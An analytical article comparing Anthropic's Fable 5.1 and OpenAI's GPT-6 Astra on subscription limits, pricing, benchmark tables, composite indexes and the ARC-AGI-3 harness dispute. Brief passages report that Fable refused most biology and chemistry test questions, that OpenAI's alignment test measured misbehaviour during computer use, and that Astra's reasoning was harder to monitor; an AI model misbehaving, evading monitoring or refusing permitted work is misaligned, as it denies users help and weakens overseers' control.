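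Subscribers to Max, Anthropic's more expensive individual plan, could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable models. Other models drew on the same allowance, so someone who had already used 70% of it on Opus had only 30% left for Fable. Fable also used up the allowance faster than other Claude models. Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription* noted that the cheaper cache reads didn't help people who paid a flat monthly fee. Pro users who bought credits at API prices presumably did benefit.

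| Plan | Access to the new model |
|---|---|
| Claude Free | None |
| Claude Pro; standard Team seats | Fable 5.1 only with paid credits |
| Claude Max; premium Team seats | Fable 5.1 for up to half of the weekly allowance |
| ChatGPT Plus | Astra in Work and Codex, roughly 5 to 45 messages per five hours; none in ordinary chat |
| ChatGPT Pro, $100 | Astra in Work and Codex; 50 chat messages a week |
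| ChatGPT Pro, $200 | Astra in Work and Codex; 200 chat messages a week |
| ChatGPT Business Standard | Astra in Work and Codex, roughly 5 to 45 messages per five hours; 15 chat messages a month |
| ChatGPT Business Premium | Astra in Work and Codex; 50 chat messages a week |

The chat limits for the Pro plans come from Notebookcheck's 7 September article, *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. The other ChatGPT figures come from two OpenAI help pages, *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* and *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. OpenAI kept updating both pages through the autumn, so the limits at launch may have been different. The range of 5 to 45 is wide because a single message can start anything from a quick edit to a long job. Weekly limits may also apply.

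OpenAI had brought back the five-hour limit for Plus users in late August to manage its computing capacity, but did not apply it to Pro (Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026)). It had also promised subscribers resets for the launch delay. It gave them two, which they could save for later, and added an automatic one on 7 September.

### Two users who preferred Astra

Pawel Jozefiak, who runs a personal AI agent on Anthropic's models, resubscribed to Codex when Astra appeared. Jozefiak (2026) states a preference for Claude at the start of *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, but calls Astra "a generation ahead at using my computer". Fable 5.1 had improved too, but it took more initiative and used up the weekly allowance faster.

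Jozefiak used both models at medium and high effort and found that Astra did the same work with fewer tokens. A week's Astra allowance lasted about five days of heavy use, leaving a two-day wait, but Jozefiak still got more done in those five days than in a week with Fable. Jozefiak attributes half of the extra capacity to OpenAI's plan and half to the model.

Jozefiak is a Claude enthusiast, which makes the praise for Astra more persuasive than an OpenAI fan's would be. But Jozefiak ran no benchmark, and had already cancelled and renewed Codex often enough to call it a running joke. The post also describes a five-hour Codex limit for Pro users, which conflicts with OpenAI's help page and Android Authority's report.

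On 5 September, the Chinese blogger 赛博禅心 (2026) compared the two companies' $200 plans in *GPT-6 Astra全量发布！比Fable更快、更好、更省钱* (roughly, "GPT-6 Astra is fully out! Faster, better and cheaper than Fable"). With one task running at a time, Fable 5.1 used about 30% of the weekly allowance per hour and Astra about 6%. If the 30% refers to the whole allowance, a subscriber would reach Anthropic's cap on Fable in less than two hours. The blogger states no allegiance, but the post is openly enthusiastic and gives no details of the tasks. The blogger also jokes that Astra might get worse within days and Fable recover.

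Both accounts are consistent with Artificial Analysis's finding that Astra uses fewer tokens. They can't show how much of the difference a subscriber noticed came from the model, because the percentage of a weekly allowance used also depends on how large each company made the allowance.

### Prices after September

OpenAI kept Astra's price unchanged that autumn and lowered the prices of its cheaper models. By the end of October it was selling GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and a fifth of Astra's. Anthropic introduced Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, 20% less than Opus 5.

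Anthropic cut the price of its top model on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new rates as $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. That was 20% less than Astra for ordinary tokens and 80% less for cache reads. If Anthropic kept its usual 25% premium for storing text, the session in the worked example would cost $5.20 with Fable 5.2, slightly less than Astra's $5.35, even with Fable still writing three times as much.

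*Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes the cut as part of a price war. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter, shortly before its planned stock market listing. The Information had reported in October that Codex was gaining on Claude Code because of lower prices. Since the September flagships had the same list prices, Codex's price advantage presumably came from Astra's lower token use and OpenAI's more generous plans and cheaper models.

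Subscribers gained less from the price war than developers did. Anthropic kept the 50% cap on Fable for Max and applied it to a new plan, Ultra, though *Claude Fable 5 on your plan* mentions some extra Fable use for a limited time after the November launch. OpenAI later doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 plan and on a new $500 plan, but left Plus unchanged.

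## Who led: OpenAI's table against independent measurements

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it called them the most advanced models in the world for coding and knowledge work. Two days later OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (roughly, "GPT-6 Astra has just arrived, with a near-perfect score on an AGI test"; 李, 2026) quotes a more specific post by Sam Altman, who believed Astra was the best model in the world for computer use, professional work, science, coding and cybersecurity.

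Both companies claimed to lead in coding and office work. Anthropic made its claim on Tuesday, before anyone could compare its models with Astra, so the claim could have been true then but no longer true by Thursday. 李 also wrote that Astra had beaten Fable 5.1 across the board in OpenAI's tests. That's nearly true of the table OpenAI published, but Fable 5.1 won two rows, including the only one that covers many kinds of work.

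### What OpenAI's table compares

By 5 September the table had 40 rows. Astra and Fable 5.1 both have scores in 17 of them, and Astra leads in 15. Here are 11 of the 17:

| Benchmark | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits) | 42.4% | 30.4% |
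| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical conversations) | 63.4% | 58.1% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | 53.3% | 50.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
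| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

The count of 15 to 2 overstates Astra's lead. FrontierCode and the ARC-AGI reasoning tests each add two rows to Astra's total, while the Intelligence Index combines nine tests in one row. On GPQA Diamond, the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

OpenAI also mixed scores from different test set-ups. Fable 5.1's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and AutomationBench match those in Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI evidently copied them and set them beside its own results for Astra. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the Claude scores come from a modified version of the benchmark. Every figure is the model's best score at any effort setting.

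OpenAI's table shows a smaller lead for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than independent testing does. The table puts Astra 2.1 points ahead of Fable 5.1, about the size of the standard error on Fable's score. Artificial Analysis tested both models itself and got 59.1% for Astra and 52.0% for Fable 5.1, a lead of 7.1 points.

The other coding rows are weaker evidence. The older Fable 5 beat Astra by 0.4 and 0.2 points on the two FrontierCode rows, although OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. OpenAI had also instructed Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. Unrequested edits had lowered Fable 5.1's score on this benchmark at high effort. OpenAI says the instruction resembles one that Astra gets in Codex and was not tuned for the test. Astra's scores may well reflect how it performs in Codex, but OpenAI doesn't mention giving the other models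 a similar instruction. On DeepSWE, Google's small and cheap Gemini 3.8 Flash came within 0.3 points of Astra, so it's doubtful that this benchmark can rank the strongest coding models.

Astra's 12-point lead on ExploitGym looks more reliable. OpenAI says in its footnotes that the lower score came from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, so Fable's strict safeguards would not explain it. However, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models, which it said made little difference because they were fast.

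Fable 5.1's eight-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam is less secure than it looks. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the exam's questions without tools, and Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 64% to 60%. Fable may have used its tools better in the earlier test, or the faulty questions may have favoured it. The row also differs between copies of OpenAI's page, as a Dutch copy from 10 September has no Astra score for the exam with tools.

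### The blank cells

Fable 5.1 has no score in 23 of the 40 rows. It had been on sale for two days, which probably explains many of the gaps. On three tests of biology and medicinal chemistry, OpenAI left Fable out because it refused most of the questions. The refusals are a drawback for biologists who want to use it, but they don't show how well it would have answered.

The missing scores matter most where OpenAI made its boldest claims. It called Astra the world's best computer-use model, but none of the three computer-use rows has a score for Fable 5.1. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary desktop software, Astra scored 72.6% and Opus 5, the closest rival with a score, got 70.2%.

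The claim that Astra is the most aligned model has even less support. Only one of the six alignment rows includes Fable 5.1. In that row, an internal OpenAI test of safety during computer use where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4%, Fable 5.1 9.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.0%. OpenAI picked the tasks to provoke misbehaviour and ran all the models in a generic harness, though it acknowledged that differences in the companies' safeguards and tools remained. The result is good news about Astra, but it's a narrow basis for calling it the most aligned model in the world, especially since OpenAI had also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

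### How a composite index can reverse a ranking

A composite index is supposed to avoid this kind of argument over individual rows. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of test scores, each counting for a fixed share of the total. The result depends on which tests are included and their weights.

Take two invented models. Model A is better with documents and Model B is better at coding.

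| | Coding test | Document test | Index, equal weights | Index, coding weighted at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 | **70** | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | 68 | **69** |

The leader has changed even though neither model has. Replacing a test can also change the leader, because it cuts the old test's weight to zero. If the replacement is harder, every model's score also falls, so a model's scores on different versions of an index can't be meaningfully compared.

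Some tests don't produce a percentage, so their scores have to be converted for the index. AA-Briefcase gives a model long office projects with thousands of source files. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then compare the submissions in pairs. Artificial Analysis uses judges from several companies because a single judge might favour work from its own model family. It combines the comparisons with pass-or-fail checks into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. To fit the rating into the current index, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 90 Elo points is worth 4.5 percentage points on the test. Because the test has a weight of 15%, that gain adds about 0.7 points to the index. A different conversion range would change how much the same gain adds.

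### Three versions of the Intelligence Index in five days

On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* ranked Astra eighth among 202 models, with 61 points on version 4.1.1. Astra was level with Sol and behind Fable 5.1, a strange result for a model that OpenAI had just called the most intelligent in the world.

The total hid large gains and losses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra hallucinated much less than Sol but did worse on four of the index's tests: professional tasks, customer support for a bank, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts.

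Artificial Analysis then changed the index twice in four days:

| Version | Date | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | In use on 3 September | | Fable 5.1 65.7, Astra 61.2, Sol 60.9 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents; dropped GPQA Diamond | Fable 5.1 first, Astra second and 4 points above Sol |
| 4.3 | 7 September | Moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0; replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA | Fable 5.1 and Astra 53 each, Sol 47 |

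Roughly a third of Astra's new six-point lead over Sol came from guessing less often, and another third came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test that was not in the index when Astra came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to get right. It has a weight of 5% in the index, so the improvement is worth about two points. Astra scored 19 points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, so that gain is worth nearly two more.

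Some programmers thought a tie between Astra and Sol was absurd, and suspected that Artificial Analysis had rushed to change the index to match people's impressions. But Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had been preparing version 5 for months, had held back updates to keep the index stable during the big launches, and was now bringing some of them forward. It wanted harder, more realistic tasks and more private tests, whose questions or answers AI companies can't see and so can't train on. Private tests made up 40% of the index in version 4.2, twice as much as before, and 45% in version 4.3.

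These are good reasons, and Fable 5.1 still came first in version 4.2. Dropping GPQA Diamond, on which Astra had the higher score, can't have favoured OpenAI. But the timing was poor. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had removed all four of the tests on which Astra had done worse than Sol. Each removal may have been sensible by itself, but a company that looks for faults in its tests after a surprising result will probably miss equally serious faults in tests that gave the results it expected. Announcing a schedule of updates in advance would help.

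Anyone quoting the index needs to give the version. Artificial Analysis's launch-day article about Astra is now dated 9 September and reports the tie at 53, while OODA Loop preserved some of the original wording. Writers could therefore have cited the same page to say either that Astra trailed Fable 5.1 or that it had drawn level.

### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding products, the Coding Agent Index, which scores a model together with its harness. On 3 September, Fable 5.1 scored 70, Opus 5 scored 68, and Astra, running in Codex, scored 67. OpenAI included this index in its launch table but left Fable 5.1's cell blank. With that score included, Fable 5.1 would have won three of the 18 rows.

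Six days later Fable 5.1 and Astra were tied at 62, with Opus 5 at 60 and Sol at 55. The likely reason is again a harder test, since Artificial Analysis had said in a post archived by the newsletter The Code that it would soon add Terminal-Bench 4.0 to this index too. Astra scored 56% on that test in Codex, compared with 37% for Sol. Astra also answered questions about existing code better than Sol did, but it scored lower on DeepSWE, with 68% to Sol's 72%. In OpenAI's own table, Astra had beaten Sol on DeepSWE.

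So in early September Anthropic had either a three-point lead in coding agents or no lead at all, depending on the day.

### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), meant for comparing models over time. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, rather than averaging scores with fixed weights. A good score on a hard test therefore raises a model's estimate more than the same score on an easy one, and Epoch can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests.

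By this measure Astra led. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| | Astra | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 166 | 164 | 162 |
| Software engineering benchmarks only | 164 | 167 | |
| Mathematics benchmarks only | 170, a record | | |

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave Astra's record as 169 instead of 166, probably because Epoch recalculates the scale as new results come in, which can change the scores of older models. The five-point difference between that 169 and Fable 5.1's 164 is not a reliable measure of the gap, because the two scores may come from different calculations. In Lee's figures, the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 is two points, half the gap between Sol and Astra.

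In Lee's breakdown, Astra led overall but trailed by three points in software engineering, so the model with the highest total was not the best one for programmers.

The case for Astra is strongest in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very hard, original problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult level. If Tier 4 has 41 problems, as nearly all the published percentages suggest, Astra missed one and Fable 5.1 missed five. Later in September, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (roughly, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen") that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem left unsolved by AI. The benchmark can no longer show which of two strong models is better at mathematics.

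Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch kept the other 20 hidden. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the hidden ones, which gives no sign that access raised its score, though the difference is too uncertain to mean much. Epoch has since revised the set. If it kept a similar number of hidden problems, a model that missed only one problem overall must have solved almost all of the hidden ones too.

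There is also evidence from outside benchmarks, which is hard to attribute to favourable test settings. Mathematicians had known for years that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. At launch OpenAI published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that lowers it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, a term nobody had managed to change for more than 80 years.

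### The scores that changed after launch

OpenAI's launch post went online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, disappeared, and came back later that afternoon with different numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, compares archived copies of the page. The last column below comes from the 5 September copy.

| Score | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September, evening | 5 September |
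|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Sol on OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

For a while, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics looked twice as large as it had that afternoon. Other edits raised Anthropic's scores on HealthBench Professional, from 56.6% to 58.1% for Fable 5.1 and from 54.5% to 56.4% for Opus 5. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose slightly, from 57.7% to 57.9%.

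OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of how the available models perform. It also said it had taken the post down for a reason unrelated to the scores, but would not give the reason. It had earlier blamed a bug in its publishing system, and then an internet outage.

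Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", running a test again under different conditions to get a better score, and said a company could do this very quickly. They also criticised OpenAI's system card for not giving the number of questions in the internal hallucination test, without which outsiders can't judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is meaningful.

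Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes. He told Forlini that the model, its settings, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to adopt a norm of saying what changed whenever they revise a score.

Chen's explanation fits the evidence better than deliberate manipulation. OpenAI reversed the changes that had most favoured Astra within two days, and none of the edits Forlini found changed which of the two flagships led on a benchmark. The hallucination test has no scores for Anthropic's models. But Reuel and Hardy are right about the documentation, and OpenAI's explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score are inconsistent. It told Fortune that the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers can't buy, which suggests that 5.5% is the fair figure.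 In its 5 September footnotes, it called the 5.5% an artefact of a turn limit that customers using maximum effort wouldn't face. A short note beside each changed number would have prevented most of this confusion.

### Which claims of leadership hold

OpenAI's claim that Astra leads Fable 5.1 in mathematics and science is well supported. In October, Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench-Science itself, and Astra came first with 63%, ahead of Opus 5.5, a newer and stronger Anthropic model, with 59%. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Astra scored 72% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%.

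The coding results are less clear. Fable 5.1 led on Epoch's software engineering scale and the first version of the Coding Agent Index, while Astra led on command-line work. Neither company had good grounds for calling its model the best at coding overall. A programmer choosing between them in September had more reason to compare prices and usage limits than coding scores.

Knowledge work, the other half of Anthropic's claim, divides more neatly:

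| Type of office work | Measure from Artificial Analysis | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Long projects with many linked tasks | AA-Briefcase | Fable 5.1 |
| Professional tasks across 44 occupations | GDPval-AA v2 | Fable 5.1, judging by each model's distance from Sol |
| Workflows across several business applications | AutomationBench-AA: Astra fully completed 41.6% and Fable 5.1 32.1% | Astra |
| Answering questions from long documents | GDP.pdf: Astra met every criterion 33.2% of the time and Fable 5.1 26.2% | Astra |

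Fable 5.1 was better at open-ended work, where a model has to decide how much to do, and Astra was better at jobs with a defined result. Astra took far fewer steps per task, which may explain why it did worse on open-ended work.

None of these leads means that a model can replace the person who normally does the work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both models and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that topped the ECI.

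The leads didn't last long either. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index on 27 October, Opus 5.5 had 58 points and Astra had 57. Six models came first on at least one of the index's nine tests. Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

In cybersecurity, Astra was probably ahead of Anthropic's models in September. In OpenAI's table it beat Opus 5 by 100% to 70% on ExploitBench and by 88.0% to 12.5% on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. ExploitGym is the only cybersecurity test that includes a score for Fable 5.1, the model Anthropic released that week. OpenAI's claims about computer use and alignment may also be true, but the company published no computer-use score for Fable 5.1 and only one alignment score, from its own test.

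## Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

The most widely quoted result from Astra's launch was its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which every leading model had scored below 1% in March. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that makes the test, published a second score of 62.7% for Astra on the same day. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, on the same hidden games. The main difference was the harness, which controlled how much of its earlier reasoning Astra could use when choosing its next move.

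### How the games work

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the shapes are for and how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

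The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps 55 for its competition and tests commercial models on the other 55, which it calls semi-private because it has to send them to the AI companies' servers. The companies must agree not to keep the data.

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the model's number of moves and squares the result. If the baseline is 20 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 100%, one that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 4%, with the attempt stopped at 100 moves. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first three of five levels can get at most 40%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, which can only offset slower levels in the same game.

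Astra could have lost points by failing levels or by wasting moves, so 62.7% isn't the share of games it finished. ARC Prize lists the higher score more precisely as 99.95%. Failing the last level of a single ten-level game would have lowered that score by about 0.3 points, so Astra must have completed every level of all 55 games.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested either 458 or 486 members of the public in San Francisco (its publications give both figures). It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Participants saw each game once and had no training. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

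The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's move count. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize changed this because one lucky early choice could set a target that other good players had no fair chance of matching.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group. Individual testers did much worse, finishing only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games. In one game, only 2 of 14 people finished. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% has therefore done much better than the typical tester.

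### What Astra could remember from one move to the next

These games can take hundreds of moves. Each move is a new request, and the model has only the earlier context that the harness resends.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid, along with earlier moves and the model's own earlier replies.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends with its next move. It can include notes to itself.
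3. The harness makes the move and keeps the reply, but discards the private reasoning.

As of July, when OpenAI examined it, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once a game's record passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 grids at a time.

Astra coped by writing very compact notes. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In another it listed the coordinates of each control and the order to use them in. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes these notes as denser and more precise than those of other models.

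The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, it also uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version instead of deleting it. With these changes, Astra no longer had to put everything it would need later into its notes.

ARC Prize ran the test and published its code, though some coverage, including TNW's, called the adapter OpenAI's harness. OpenAI designed the features the adapter uses.

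### The scores at each effort level

ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings in each harness:

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
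| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other. The 99.9% is the best of six adapter runs, and ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once rather than average several attempts, so the small differences within the adapter column probably mean little. OpenAI seems to have replaced the 98.6% figure with the higher one late. TNW reported that the draft launch post OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, while the live version gave 99.99%.

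With the effort setting at "none" (bottom row), Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. In these games, access to what it had already learned helped Astra far more than extra thought before each move.

At the "none" setting, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 61 points. Much of that gain presumably came from how the adapter handles the game's history.

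In the Standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high at "none" as at "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the harness may be responsible. A model that can't reason privately has to do its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, Astra may have done some of that working in private and lost it after every move. This is only a plausible guess, because each setting was run once.

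Astra usually cost more to run at lower effort settings, the reverse of what Willison found with Fable 5.1's drawings. It probably made more moves when it used less reasoning on each one, and each move added the cost of sending the history again. The adapter was cheaper at every effort setting. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

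Even the adapter run, which scored 99.9%, cost more than paying a person, at about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. That comes to about $35 per game solved, including the bonus and assuming a failure rate similar to that on the public games.

### Why 99.9% against 7.8% is the wrong comparison

Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, but many reports compared the two scores. TNW also published the comparison and later corrected it.

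In the Standard harness, with both models at maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, scored 7.8%. Astra's score is still eight times Sol's. The gap between these two scores accounts for about 55 of the 92 points in the popular comparison. The other 37 appeared when ARC Prize gave Astra a better memory.

Careful readers could have learned this on the first day. Buntz (2026) put the lower figure in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, and Willison gave both scores with their costs.

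OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026, had already shown how much the harness affected Sol's score. OpenAI's researchers had been puzzled that a model that could finish Pokémon FireRed could barely play these games. When they preserved Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, the two features that the adapter later used, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it wrote a sixth as much output.

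OpenAI ran that experiment on the 25 public games, so 38.3% can't be used as Sol's missing adapter score on the hidden ones. It is also unclear which set is harder, because ARC Prize's technical paper describes the public games as easier and its testing policy describes them as harder. Still, 38.3% is the closest available figure to a Sol score with good memory, and Astra's 99.9% is more than 60 points higher. Astra was much better than Sol at these games with or without the adapter.

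The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported in July that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, then the official record. This comparison also mixed scores from different sets of games, because Opus 5 had earned its score on the hidden ones.

None of these numbers settled the contest with Anthropic. ARC Prize has never published an ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.1.

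### Did Astra learn faster than people?

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here, because it thought a model would explore much more than a person even in games it eventually solved.

The comparison is strict on Astra in one respect, because the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. In other ways it favours Astra. ARC Prize counts moves but not thinking, so a model can consider dozens of possibilities before making a move without lowering its score. People could also stop and think, but they had a limited session and earned $5 for solving a game, however many moves it took, so many of them had good reason to try things quickly and see what happened.

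The result therefore shows that Astra needed less experience of a game than people did, but the cost of $342 per game suggests that it didn't need less effort.

### Which score should count?

OpenAI defends the adapter by saying that ChatGPT and Codex already work this way. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and any developer can turn on the same features. A harness that discards that reasoning tests Astra under conditions that few customers would choose.

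François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC test in 2019 and co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this when he responded to the July experiment. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings open to all API users fair. He conceded that different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought that acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

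Harnesses built for these games can produce very high scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes one that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. With this harness, two older Claude models reached 99% on the public games and Sol reached 95%. Astra was therefore not the first model to get close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did so on hidden games and with general-purpose features.

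That difference matters because a specialised harness may work only on the kind of game its designers had in mind. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University, the score rose from zero to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at zero on another.

The argument for the Standard harness is that comparing companies requires a common interface. Without one, the scores compare whole products, as the Claude Code and Codex results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 did. ARC Prize also believes that a true AGI should be able to manage with the simple interface by deciding for itself what to write down. In March it had even planned to keep harness-assisted scores off its official leaderboard.

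But giving every model the same interface disadvantages some more than others. When the harness deletes private reasoning, a model trained to rely on it loses more than a model that reasons in its visible output. The Decoder reported a related dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features the Claude API already offered. If it did, the common interface favoured Anthropic.

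The Standard harness is also a poor match for the human test. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. The adapter comes closer to those conditions, so its score is better for comparing Astra with people. The Standard score is better for measuring progress from Sol to Astra, because ARC Prize tested both models with that harness.

ARC Prize decided to report both scores, with labels. It had anticipated part of the problem in its technical paper, where it predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products. This had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and became part of OpenAI's models.

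### What ARC Prize concluded

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" and said the model had cleared the bar set by ARC-AGI-3. It also said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, but that does not show that it meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark covers one narrow kind of skill. Its games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a few possible actions, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas most work outside a game is messier. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

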